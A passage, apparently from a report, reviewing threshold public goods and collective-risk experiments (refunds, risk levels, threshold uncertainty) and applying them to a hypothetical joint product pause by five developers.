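| 65 | 38 | 2.9 | 25 | 79% |

With the step return fixed at 2, more than tripling the net reward made no consistent difference. With the net reward fixed at 25, the success rate rose from 30 to 44 to 79 per cent as the step return increased. However, Alberti and Cartwright summarise the evidence as showing that a high net reward goes with worse results in early rounds and better results once players have experience.

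In the comparison at a fixed net reward, part of the difference could also come from how much the groups had to give up. Groups with the highest step return had to give up only 24 per cent of their tokens to succeed, while those with the lowest had to give up 80 per cent.

Alberti and Cartwright therefore kept the step return at 2 and varied how much players had relative to the target. They tested 120 students in groups of five and found a U-shaped pattern. Groups succeeded in 70 per cent of rounds when they needed 18 per cent of their tokens, in 50 per cent when they needed 45 per cent, and in 71 per cent when they needed 91 per cent. The conflict is worst in the middle, because shirking saves little when the target takes few tokens and causes the group to fail when it takes nearly all of them. This resembles the theoretical result that requiring all five developers to pause leaves less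 room for free riding than requiring three. With only four or five groups per condition, though, the evidence for the U shape is fairly weak.

The same experiment shows why a group's average total is a poor guide to its success. In the groups that succeeded half the time, the average total was 124.7 tokens, almost exactly the 125 they needed. They failed because their totals varied from round to round and sometimes fell below the target.

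### Refunds, rebates and repetition

Cadsby and Maynes measured the effect of refunds in groups of ten with thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 tokens. In the last five rounds, a refund increased total contributions by about 24 tokens when the threshold was 50 and by about 60 when it was 75. It had no reliable effect at 25, where groups with a decent reward often reached the threshold without a refund.

Higher contributions don't always mean more success. With a target of 50 tokens and a low reward of 7.5 tokens per player, a group without refunds had almost stopped contributing by the end and never succeeded. A group with refunds averaged 49.2 tokens in its last five rounds but reached 50 in only two of them, because its members still tried to contribute slightly less than their share.

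Refunds also change the effect of a higher threshold. Raising the provision point by 10 tokens while keeping the net reward constant led to about half a success fewer in the last five rounds without refunds, but had no significant effect with them. This makes sense if people dislike high thresholds mainly because they have more to lose when others contribute too little.

Refunds can be partial. Feige (2016), in *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*, describes the refund as a rate anywhere from zero to full repayment. A developer that could end its pause early if too few others joined would get a partial refund in this sense, but it would not recover the time it had already lost.

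Rebates, by contrast, apply when the group collects more than it needs. Without a rebate, the excess is lost. Returning it reduces what players lose by contributing too much. According to Li and colleagues, Marks and Croson found that a proportional rebate made no significant difference to contributions when players had full information, but Gailmard and Palfrey found that it raised contributions when players knew only their own benefit.

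Li and colleagues tested two other rules and found that a rebate can increase contributions without increasing success. Suppose a project costs 15 and three people offer 10, 6 and 2. Under a "uniform price cap", each person pays their own offer or a common cap, whichever is lower. A cap of 7 collects 7, 6 and 2, which is exactly enough. Under a "uniform price auction", everyone who pays must pay the same price. The project needs three people paying 5 or two paying 7.5, but only two offered at least 5 and only one offered at least 7.5, so it fails even though the offers total 18. Of the four rules they compared, the auction drew the highest contributions but had the lowest success rate, and the cap had the highest success rate. Both would be hard to apply to a pause, because nobody can hand back surplus months of delay.

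The effect of repetition depends on the reward for success. In ordinary public goods games, contributions typically decline over repeated rounds. Cadsby and Maynes found the same decline when rewards were low, but contributions settled near the target when rewards were high enough. Even then, results depended on who was in the group. Of two groups with the same target of 50 and reward of 30, one succeeded in eleven of 25 rounds and the other in one. Two of the ten members of the unsuccessful group gave almost nothing throughout.

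In Alberti and Cartwright's experiment, success in the standard design fell from 60 per cent in the first five rounds to 35 per cent in the last five. When players had less or more money than in that design but faced the same target, success rose from 44 to 72 per cent. Cadsby and colleagues had found that success rose over time in the standard design, so it isn't settled whether groups there succeed more or less often as they gain experience.

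### The figure of 40 to 60 per cent

Researchers often say that groups reach the threshold about 40 to 60 per cent of the time. Alberti and Cartwright give this range as typical and attribute it to Croson and Marks (2000). It refers to the share of rounds in which a group succeeds, not the share of groups that can cooperate.

The standard five-player design fits the range of 40 to 60 per cent well. In the experiments that Alberti and Cartwright list, together with their own, groups playing it succeeded in 44 to 63 per cent of rounds. Across all designs in the same list, which covers only repeated games with refunds and no rebates, success rates run from 10 to 86 per cent. The lowest figure comes from groups of ten with a high target and a small reward, and the highest from a single group of five with an easy target. Even a step return of 8, higher than the developers' 6.7, produced success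 rates of only 48 and 71 per cent in two groups of ten. The 40 to 60 per cent range is therefore a poor forecast for a new situation.

The stakes in all these experiments are small. Alberti and Cartwright's participants earned £10.70 on average, and each earned about 12 pence less from a failed round than from a successful one with an equal split. Spiller and Bolle's participants earned about €23 for 45 minutes. Most participants in such studies are students who don't know who in the room they are playing with, and the instructions give the exact threshold. They can also learn from a failure, because another round follows. Companies deciding whether to delay a major product know their rivals, have far more to lose and may get only one attempt.

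### Preventing a public bad

In most of these experiments, people choose whether to give something up to create a benefit, whereas a pause requires developers to refrain from something profitable. Players in Spiller and Bolle's reversed games face this second kind of choice. The table compares the share who held back in these games with the share who contributed in the equivalent games about providing a good.

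| Cooperators required | Contributed to a good | Held back to prevent a bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 36% | 33% |
| 2 of 4 | 53% | 47% |
| 3 of 4 | 62% | 59% |
| 4 of 4 | 77% | 72% |

Holding back was slightly less common than contributing at every threshold, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In the second half of the sessions, 94 per cent held back when all four had to, compared with 90 per cent who contributed in the equivalent game. Spiller and Bolle point out that this is unusual, because studies of ordinary public goods games regularly find less cooperation when the task is to refrain from harm.

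The decline in restraint that Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman found is still a warning for the developers, because the groups that stayed together in that experiment had the same size and threshold as the group in the example. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results diverge.

*Steady steps versus sudden shifts* (Kas, Hardisty and Handgraaf, 2021) tested whether a threshold makes restraint easier than a danger that grows steadily with every harmful act. The study involved 120 people in Vancouver, who played in groups of three. Each participant played a lakeside company with 30 units of pollution, which they could treat for $1 million each or dump for free. In the threshold version, the group paid $180 million if it dumped more than 45 of its 90 units, and nothing otherwise. In the steady version, every dumped unit cost the group $2 million. Dumping everything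 therefore cost $180 million in both versions, and the members shared the bill equally.

With equal amounts of pollution, participants treated about 35 per cent of it in the threshold version and 12 per cent in the steady one. The threshold gave them a selfish reason to cooperate. They were more likely to treat more than half of their own pollution if doing so would have saved the group in the previous round, as with Spiller and Bolle's pivotal players. Kas and colleagues found no such effect in the steady version.

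Still, 35 per cent is well short of the 50 per cent needed to stay under the limit. Once a group expects to exceed the limit, each member does best by dumping everything. In unequal groups, whose members had 20, 30 and 40 units, the share of rounds under the limit fell by about 12 percentage points with each block of ten rounds, while in equal groups it held steady.

That decline did not clearly recur in a second experiment with 129 people, all playing threshold games. Kas and colleagues again compared equal and unequal groups, and also gave some groups a limit that three people couldn't meet by treating equal amounts. They expected both inequality and the uneven split to reduce cooperation, but average cooperation was similar in all four conditions. Equal groups whose limit could be split evenly stayed under it in a little under half of the rounds.

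## Do people pay to avert a shared loss that is only probable?

In the collective-risk dilemma that Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008, each player decides whether to give up some money now to protect the rest from possible loss. The five developers face the same kind of choice.

### Six players, ten rounds, €120

Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they simultaneously put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and then learn what the others gave. The account must hold €120 by the end, half of their combined starting money, which they reach exactly if everyone gives €2 every round. Nobody gets a refund. If the group reaches the target, each player takes home whatever they have left. If the group falls short, they lose all their remaining money with a probability known in advance, which is 90, 50 or 10 per cent depending on the version of the game.

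A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps the other €20. If nobody in a group gives anything, each player keeps €40 with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, which is €4, €20 or €36 on average.

By the same arithmetic, a player who cares only about average earnings would give up to €36 of the €40 to remove a 90 per cent risk, and up to €4 to remove a 10 per cent risk. Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, use this kind of condition to find the equilibria of a similar game, in which players who miss the target have a two-thirds chance of losing three quarters of their money.

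The table sets these incentives beside the results, which Cloos and Greiff (2021) summarise in *Combating Climate Change*.

| Chance of loss | Fair share, group succeeds | Nobody gives | Most a player should pay | Groups that succeeded | Average collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | €36 | 5 of 10 | €118.2 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 | €92.2 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | €4 | 0 of 10 | €73.0 |

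When the risk of loss is 90 per cent, the players have a coordination problem. They all gain if the group reaches the target, but as in other provision-point games, many ways of dividing the cost are equilibria, and so is everyone giving nothing. At 10 per cent, the six players together should be willing to pay at most €24, so no equilibrium reaches the target and the sensible course is to keep the money and take the risk. At 50 per cent, only an equal split can reach the target in equilibrium, and it gives each player the same average payoff as giving nothing. A cautious player would still prefer €20 for certain to a 50 per cent chance of €40.

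That boundary lies at 50 per cent only because the target is half of the group's wealth. If the target were a tenth of it, a risk above 10 per cent would be enough. A developer that pauses gives up only a twentieth of what it has at stake, so a pause that decides the outcome is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 5 percentage points. Milinski's players were considering a very expensive precaution, so their results don't show that people take precautions only against near-certain disasters.

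### Near misses

Even with a 90 per cent chance of loss, half of the ten groups failed, though not by much. The ten groups collected €118.2 on average. Since the five successful ones must have collected at least €120 each, the other five averaged at most about €116. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* describes a narrow miss as the worst possible outcome. In a group that stops at €116, each player has given away more than €19 and has a 10 per cent chance of keeping the remaining €20 or so, and can therefore expect to keep about €2. If they had all given nothing, each could have expected €4.

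Players did badly at lower risks as well. In the 50 per cent version, the nine unsuccessful groups contributed at most €89 on average, which left each player with about €25 and an even chance of losing it. Their expected payoff was around €13, compared with €20 if everyone had paid their full share or nobody had paid at all. At 10 per cent, the average player gave about €12 and could expect to take home €25, instead of the €36 expected by giving nothing.

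So people did respond to the risk, but they also gave substantial amounts when giving made no financial sense. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, thought the likely reason was the briefing on climate change that players received beforehand. She wrote that people are "willing to gamble for the climate", the news agency IPS reported.

Each version had only ten groups, so the success counts are a rough measure. Five successes against one could fairly easily arise by chance, though five against none is harder to attribute to chance, and the average contributions differ in the same direction.

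### Why groups with every reason to succeed fell short

Almost everyone gave €2 in the first round, at all three levels of risk. Cloos and Greiff report that willingness to contribute then declined, especially at 50 and 10 per cent. Even a small decline matters, because if two of the group's 60 decisions are €0 instead of €2, somebody has to give €4 twice to make up for it.

Suppose a group has €118 before the last round and each player has about €20 left. One more gift of €2 would save everybody's money, but each player would prefer that someone else give it. This is a volunteer's dilemma. At a 90 per cent risk, if nobody else gives, a player keeps €18 by giving and can expect only €2 by not giving. Even so, in the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player gives with a probability of only about 36 per cent, and about 7 per cent of the time nobody gives and the group falls €2 short.

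A group that is exactly on schedule enters the last round with €108 and needs €12 more. All six players can give €2, or some can give €4 to cover for those who give nothing. A player who doubts the others can give €4, which may be wasted, or give nothing and hope to avoid the loss. A group that needs more than €24 in the last round can't reach the target, because each of the six players can give at most €4.

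A group that should never have started paying may still have good reason to finish, because what players have already spent should not discourage them. Someone with €22 left who can complete the target by giving €2 keeps €20 for certain. Refusing leaves €2.20 on average when the risk is 90 per cent, and still only €19.80 when it is 10 per cent.

People also differ in how they respond to one another. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, asked players of a similar game what they would give if most of their group gave a fair share, and what they would give if most gave less. About 27 per cent of the players they classified said they would give less when others gave more. This is a reasonable way to save money if the group will reach the target anyway, but the group could miss it if several members do this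 at once.

Dreber told IPS that groups that failed might learn to do better if they played again, but later evidence is less encouraging. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) surprised players with a second game. When players could give only 0, 2 or 4 in each round, groups that had lost because of free riders tended to give up in the second game. Cooperation held up when players could give any whole number from 0 to 4. The researchers suggest that a player who can give 1 instead of 0 can be a little selfish without provoking the others.

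### Later tests of the size of the risk

Szekely and colleagues ran the longest test, in which 286 people in Spain played one game a day for 28 days. Each day the experimenters put them into new groups of six and gave each person 100 points. A group had to contribute 300 points, again half of its wealth, and its members each chose their contribution once, at the same time. If the group fell short, its members lost their remaining points for that day with a probability of 90 or 60 per cent. Each person played for two weeks at each level of risk.

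Groups succeeded in 75 per cent of games at the higher risk and 48 per cent at the lower one. Players gave only slightly more at the higher risk, an average of 52.2 points compared with 48.0, but the fair share of 50 lies between the two. The experimenters destroyed the contributions, so nobody could have given to support a good cause. A fair share was also the better bet in both versions, because it left a player with 50 points if the group succeeded, while giving nothing in a failing group left an average of 10 at the higher risk and 40 at the lower one.

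The players' history mattered too. When the risk rose from 60 to 90 per cent, average contributions reached the high-risk level the next day. When the risk fell, contributions declined by only about a third of a point a day. Szekely and colleagues attribute this to social norms, which they found to be stronger under high risk. Groups that started with high risk succeeded in 82 per cent of their high-risk games, compared with 67 per cent for groups that first played two weeks at low risk. However, the two sequences involved different people and ran in different months, and far more participants dropped out of one than the other.

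Success rates at a given risk vary widely between experiments. Only one of Milinski's groups succeeded at a 50 per cent risk. Terrucha and colleagues used the same risk with groups of four, whose members started with 40 each and together needed to contribute 80. Of the groups whose members played for themselves and could choose contributions of any whole number from 0 to 4, 91 per cent succeeded. Waichman and colleagues cite Tavoni and colleagues (2011), who found that half of the groups with equal wealth succeeded at a 50 per cent risk, in a game where the computer made the contributions in the first three rounds.

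Two other recent experiments replaced the probable loss with a certain one, so that groups that missed the target always lost 90 per cent of what they had left. In *Cooperative climate action under background risk* (Luo, de Boer and colleagues, 2025), students in Bonn played without communicating. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), players in Australia could announce non-binding pledges. The table compares the results for players with equal wealth and a known target.

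| Experiment | Loss if the group fails | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues | Everything, 90% chance | 5 of 10 groups |
| Szekely and colleagues | Everything, 90% chance | 75% of games |
| Szekely and colleagues | Everything, 60% chance | 48% of games |
| Milinski and colleagues | Everything, 50% chance | 1 of 10 groups |
| Tavoni and colleagues | Everything, 50% chance | 50% of groups |
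| Terrucha and colleagues | Everything, 50% chance | 91% of groups (finer choices) |
| Luo and colleagues | 90% of savings, certain | 15 of 17 groups |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | 90% of savings, certain | 9 of 10 groups |

Groups did better when facing a certain loss of 90 per cent of their savings than when facing a 90 per cent chance of losing everything, although the average loss is the same. One possible reason is that a failing group has no chance of escaping a certain loss. But the experiments also differ in their participants, their stakes and whether players could communicate, and none of them compared the two kinds of loss directly. Comparisons within experiments are more reliable, and they show more success at higher risks. Cloos and Greiff found the same when they varied the share of savings that a failing group would lose.

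### Risks that nobody can measure

These players all knew the odds, but the developers would not. If players are unsure of the risk but care only about their average earnings, only their best estimate of it should matter. They should then treat a risk that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent as a risk of 50 per cent. This fits the finding in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* that cooperation survives uncertainty about how much damage a group will suffer if it crosses a known threshold. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies harms cooperation much more.

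Information about the risk can still be valuable. Suppose the players in Milinski's game faced such an unknown risk but could learn it before they began. They would pay when it was above 50 per cent and keep their money when it was below. If they always coordinated, each would earn €25 on average, compared with €20 without the information. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) models this choice. Some agents always cooperate, some never do, and others pay to find out the risk and cooperate only if it exceeds the level they will tolerate.

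If estimates are biased, so that each developer privately believes the danger is half as great as it really is, developers have the incentives of a game with half the risk. In Milinski's game, this would reduce a 90 per cent risk to 45 per cent, at which paying a fair share is no longer worthwhile.

### Danger that remains after success

In the standard game, a group that reaches the target is completely safe. Luo and colleagues tested what happens when some risk remains. They gave 312 people 40 tokens each, with the usual target of 120. In one version, players also faced a 20 per cent risk of losing everything they had left, whether or not their group reached the target. Economic theory predicts that cautious people who face an unavoidable risk will become more careful about other risks. Contributing is a gamble, since the other players may not do their part, so Luo and colleagues expected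 the added risk to reduce contributions.

The experimenters did not find this. With the extra risk, 15 of 17 groups succeeded, as many as without it. In a third version, they kept the extra risk but multiplied players' savings by 1.25 to compensate, and 17 of 18 groups succeeded. Groups in both versions with the extra risk even gave more in the first round, about 13 tokens compared with 11 in the version without it.

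The incentives help to explain this. The extra risk reduces the value of giving a fair share in a successful group from 20 tokens to 16, but it also reduces the value of giving nothing in a failing group from 4 to 3.2, so the first is still worth five times as much as the second. A remaining risk would matter far more if the original danger were smaller. If success in Milinski's game lowered a 60 per cent risk to 20 per cent instead of removing it, giving a fair share would be worth €16, no more than giving nothing. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a 90 per cent loss favours cooperation and that their result may not hold for smaller losses. They also spent the contributions on real carbon emission certificates, which may have made people more generous.

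Luo and colleagues measured attitudes to risk with a separate set of lotteries and found no significant relationship between those attitudes and contributions. Caution could raise or lower contributions, since a cautious person has reason to fear both the collective loss and paying for nothing.

### Cliffs and slopes

Fischbacher, Güth and Levati (2011), in *Crossing the Point of No Return*, combined an ordinary public good with a sudden loss. Each of four players had 10 points, and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each player. If the group's contributions fell below its "point of no return", everyone's earnings dropped by 9 per cent in one version and by 50 per cent in another.

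The penalty for missing the threshold can deter free-riding only if it is large enough. Suppose the group needs 32 points and each player gives 8, which leaves each with 14.8. A player who gives nothing would earn 19.6 before the penalty. A 50 per cent cut reduces this to 9.8, so contributing is better. A 9 per cent cut leaves 17.8, so the player earns more by giving nothing, even though the group misses the threshold. In the experiment, with 384 students, contributions were higher when the possible damage was greater. Many players still gave too little, particularly when each had only part of the information about where the threshold was.

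Real dangers may also grow gradually as a group falls further short of its target. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, argue that the way risk rises with the shortfall strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible. In a variant of Milinski's game, for example, the risk could fall in a straight line from 90 per cent when the group gives nothing to zero when it gives €120, so that each euro removes 0.75 percentage points.

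A narrow miss is now almost harmless. If the group stops at €100, the remaining risk is 15 per cent and each player can expect to keep about €19.80, compared with €2.30 in the original game. The group does best by contributing about €113 in total, because each euro beyond that reduces its expected loss by less than a euro.

But players no longer have an individual incentive to give that much. When the group has €100, giving another euro costs a player 85 cents in expected savings and brings that player a benefit of about 18 cents. If all players give the same amount and nobody can gain by changing their own contribution, each gives only about €3.80. Each then expects to earn just under €10, half of what they could have had. The gradual version is close to the prisoner's dilemma that the five developers would face if every pause reduced the danger by the same amount.

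Experimental results are consistent with this. According to Waichman and colleagues, Brown and Kroll (2017) found that 60 per cent of groups with equal wealth reached a known target when the probability of loss was fixed, but only 25 per cent did so when that probability depended on how much they gave. Reaching the target is a harsh measure of success in the second case, because a group that fell slightly short would still have removed most of the risk.

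### From laboratory losses to real ones

As in other threshold experiments, the stakes are small, and participants can lose only money the experimenters have just given them. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a player's entire stake was €10, and everyone received another €10 for turning up. Higher stakes might make people more careful to avoid missing the target but would also make a wasted contribution more painful, so it isn't clear which way the results would change.

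The losses also come within minutes or, at most, weeks. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a variant in which players kept whatever they hadn't contributed even if the group failed, but the group had to succeed to secure a separate bonus of €45 each. Cloos and Greiff report that seven of ten groups succeeded when players would receive the bonus the next day, and four of eleven when they had to wait longer. None of eleven groups succeeded when the experimenters would instead spend the bonus on planting oak trees, which would mainly benefit future generations.

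If free riders keep part of their money whatever happens, their position is more like that of a business that can pay out its profits before a disaster. Cloos and Greiff describe another experiment of this kind, from 2011, in which players had a safe spending fund and a separate endowment that they had a 90 per cent chance of losing if the group contributed less than €120. Every group succeeded when its members each had a €40 fund and a €60 endowment, but none did when they had €20 and €30. Success would still have left the poorer players with €30 each instead of an expected €23, but they would have had to hand over their entire spending fund.

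Companies and governments act through people who answer to others. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, came closer to this by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. Terrucha and colleagues had some players write simple programs that contributed for them and could not be changed during a game, much as an organisation might commit to a policy. Players with programs contributed in more rounds, but their groups hit the target less accurately. With the finer choices, these groups succeeded significantly less often than groups whose members played for themselves.

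Another simplification concerns what happens when a participant leaves. In the flood game in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), five people must contribute an average of six tokens each or face an 80 per cent chance of losing everything. If somebody drops out, the experimenters lower the target by six tokens. A developer that left a joint pause would not make the danger easier to avert. If three of five developers had to pause, three of the remaining four would still have to.

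Finally, a free rider in the standard game keeps its own money but takes nothing from contributors. Cloos and Greiff suspected that this made earlier results too optimistic, so they let some players withdraw up to 3 units per round from the common account. Fewer groups reached the target when withdrawals were possible, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even this version does not reproduce competition between companies, where a developer that keeps racing might win customers from those that pause.

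## What happens when nobody knows where the threshold lies?

In the games so far, players have known how many of them must act or how much they must collect. Outside the laboratory, people may know that a threshold exists but not where it is. A fishing fleet can't tell how far a stock can shrink before it collapses, and doctors don't know how much antibiotic use will make a disease resistant. Barrett argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) that this uncertainty can remove the main advantage of a known threshold, which is that it gives players a selfish reason to cooperate, and turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

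### How the prisoner's dilemma returns

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range w units wide. Once total contributions are inside that range, each extra unit raises the chance of success by 1/w. If success is worth b to each of n players, the extra unit is worth b/w to the player who contributes it and n × b/w to the whole group.

Suppose each unit contributed costs c, and each of the n players receives b if the group meets the threshold. A contributor gains from giving a unit only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than b/c, but the group gains as long as the range is no wider than n × b/c. Between these two widths, everyone would be better off if all contributed, yet each player does better by contributing nothing.

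For the five developers, b/c is 20/5 = 4 and n × b/c is 20. If k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5, there are five possible thresholds, which is just too many for a developer to gain by pausing. Each pause raises the chance of success by a fifth, so it is worth 20/5 = 4 to the developer that makes it and costs that developer 5. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example with no threshold, so nobody pauses, although each developer would get 15 if all five did.

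Suppose the developers know that k is either 3 or 4, with equal probability. The third and fourth pauses are then worth 10 each. If four developers are pausing, one that drops out saves 5 but loses 10, so a joint pause of four is an equilibrium again. The table compares several states of knowledge, treating the listed values of k as equally likely.

| Possible values of k | Value of a pause that may be decisive | Developers pausing in the best equilibrium |
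|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 3 |
| 3 or 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 6.7 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 4 | 0 |

With a little uncertainty about the threshold, four actors pause instead of three, because the fourth provides insurance, but with more uncertainty nobody pauses. In the first three rows, "nobody pauses" is also an equilibrium.

The last row depends heavily on the cost of pausing. If that cost were 3 instead of 5, each developer would gain more from pausing than it cost them, whatever the others did, so all five would pause. Uncertainty would then remove both the temptation to free-ride and the fear of pausing for nothing.

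The probability of each threshold within the range matters, as well as the width of the range. Suppose five developers are 90 per cent sure that three pauses are enough, and think four are needed otherwise. A fourth developer would give up 5 by pausing and get only 2 in return, although its pause would be worth 10 to all five together. In equilibrium only three pause, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of failure that the group would be better off removing. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (1990) found that groups often contribute too little in every equilibrium when the threshold is uncertain. This always happens when there is enough uncertainty, and for some distributions even the slightest uncertainty is enough.

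### An experiment with poker chips

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the theory in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), with 400 students in Magdeburg split into 40 groups of ten. Ten groups played each version of the game. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Every chip returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

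Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips of their own. Neither was binding. After five practice games with changing partners, they played once for money. The instructions did not mention climate change.

When players know that the group needs 150 chips, each can buy 15 for €6. If everyone does, each player finishes €12.50 ahead, including the returns on the chips, compared with a loss of €4 if nobody buys any. No player gains by buying fewer than 15 if the others each buy 15.

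When the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, a €1 chip bought within that range is worth €2 to the group, counting the lower risk and the returns, but only €0.20 to its buyer. The group does best if everyone buys all 20 chips, which leaves each player €10 ahead. A player who buys only the ten cheap chips while the others buy 20 can expect €18 instead of €10.

The experiment also included versions in which the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20.

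| Threshold | Loss | Average proposal for the group | Average pledge per player | Average bought by the group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151.9 | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 149.1 | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 166.3 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 167.0 | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of the 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of success. The other four had a chance of between 7 and 20 per cent, and all four failed. Both failures with a known threshold happened because one player in the group bought far fewer chips than pledged.

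When the threshold was uncertain, players pledged more chips but bought about half as many as when it was known. Had they kept their pledges in the third version, the average group would have bought 158 chips and had a 58 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. But 82 per cent of players bought fewer than they had pledged. When only the size of the loss was uncertain, 98 per cent bought at least as many as they had pledged.

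The theory correctly predicted the failures but not how individuals behaved. It predicted that nobody would buy chips when the threshold was uncertain, but only about 30 per cent of players bought none. A slightly larger share bought exactly the ten cheap chips.

Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect. As with an unknown risk, only the average matters to players who care only about average earnings, so a decisive pause with equal odds of being worth 10 or 30 is as attractive as one worth 20. Uncertainty about the threshold, however, divides the same benefit among several pauses, any of which could be the decisive one, while each developer pays the full cost of its own pause.

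Wishful thinking does not seem to explain the failures. In experiments on shared resources of unknown size, people tend to overestimate how much there is and take too much, but Barrett and Dannenberg's players gave estimates of the threshold that were close to its true average. Cautious players also bought about as many chips as bold ones.

### How narrow must the range be?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation returns as the range of possible thresholds narrows. In their game, an expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Buying one is worthwhile only if it reduces the buyer's expected loss by at least that much, so the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide (15 ÷ 0.95). They added three narrower ranges to the two versions they had already run, again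 with ten groups of ten for each.

| Range of the threshold | Chips needed to be safe | Average bought | Players who kept their pledge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 150.9 | 98% | 8 of 10 groups safe |
| 145–155 | 155 | 153.5 | 80% | 4 groups safe, 6 at some risk |
| 140–160 | 160 | 117.4 | 55% | No group had a chance |
| 135–165 | 165 | 112.9 | 46% | No group had a chance |
| 100–200 | 200 | 77.2 | 18% | One group had a 7% chance |

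Cooperation broke down as the range widened from 10 to 20 chips, as the theory predicts. Groups facing the 145–155 range did well even though they couldn't split 155 chips equally. With the 140–160 range, the most successful group bought 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold, so none of the expensive chips these groups bought gave any protection.

The figure of 15.8 applies only to these payoffs. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, the same condition would allow a range 100 chips wide, so full cooperation would be an equilibrium even if the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200. How precisely players must know the threshold depends on what they stand to lose and what the last units of effort cost. In a real case, cooperation could be possible under much more or much less uncertainty than in this experiment.

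### When even the odds are unknown

In these experiments, players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Economists call uncertainty with known odds risk, and uncertainty with unknown odds ambiguity. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues compared the two in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (2014), using a version of Milinski's six-player game in which a group that missed the threshold always lost 90 per cent of its remaining money.

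One set of groups knew that the threshold was €120. For a second set, the threshold was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240. For a third set, one participant went into another room and distributed 52 balls among these 13 values in any way they liked, without knowing why. One ball drawn from the 52 then set the threshold, so not even the experimenters knew the odds. Ten groups played each version.

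| What players knew | Average collected | Lowest and highest | Groups that collected €100 | Groups that collected €120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold | €121.2 | €120–126 | 10 | 10 |
| The odds | €101.4 | €58–122 | 6 | 2 |
| Only the range | €83.0 | €26–118 | 4 | 0 |

The drop from €121 to €101 left the players who knew the odds very close, on average, to the group's best total. That total is €100 when every threshold value is equally likely, because the more players give, the less money they have left to protect. A purely selfish group would have contributed €40 at most. Uncertainty still made players poorer, since even at the best total each could expect only €12, compared with €20 when they knew the threshold.

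The further drop to €83 is harder to interpret. Contributions varied so much that the difference between known and unknown odds was not statistically significant once Dannenberg and colleagues controlled for players' first proposals and first-round contributions. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, included groups who knew that thresholds near €120 were the most likely. Only two of ten of these groups collected €120, the same as when all values were equally likely.

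Under uncertainty, players paid close attention to what others did at the start. The group that collected only €26 gave €6 in the first round, while the one that reached €118 gave €14. First-round contributions were a good predictor of later ones under both kinds of uncertainty, but players' proposals for the group predicted little when the odds were unknown. With unknown odds, 40 per cent of players said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3 per cent when the threshold was known.

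### When uncertainty does no harm

Other experiments have found that uncertainty makes little difference or even increases contributions. McBride's *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (2010) used a yes-or-no game very similar to the developers'. Each student in a group of five had one token to give or keep, and the threshold was 3, anywhere from 2 to 4, or anywhere from 1 to 5. Reaching the threshold was worth three or six tokens to each player.

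McBride's prediction follows from the pivot condition. Widening the range makes thresholds near the middle less likely and those at the edges more likely. If success is valuable enough, even a one-in-five chance of being decisive justifies contributing, so more people should contribute as the range widens. With a reward of six tokens, the number of contributors should rise from three to four and then to five. With a reward of three tokens, the number should fall from three to none when the known threshold is replaced by the full range.

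Contributions moved in the predicted directions, but only slightly. With a reward of six, an average of 3.43 players contributed in the later rounds when the threshold was known, and 3.56 when it could be anything from 1 to 5. With the lower reward, the average fell from 2.67 to 2.30. In three of the seven sessions where the range changed partway through, contributions moved opposite to the prediction. Players responded to their own estimates of how likely they were to be decisive, but much less sharply than the theory assumes.

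Uncertainty about the threshold can make groups less likely to reach it, even when it increases contributions. If McBride's players decided independently, their average contributions with the higher reward imply that groups would reach a known threshold of three about 82 per cent of the time, but an unknown one only about 71 per cent.

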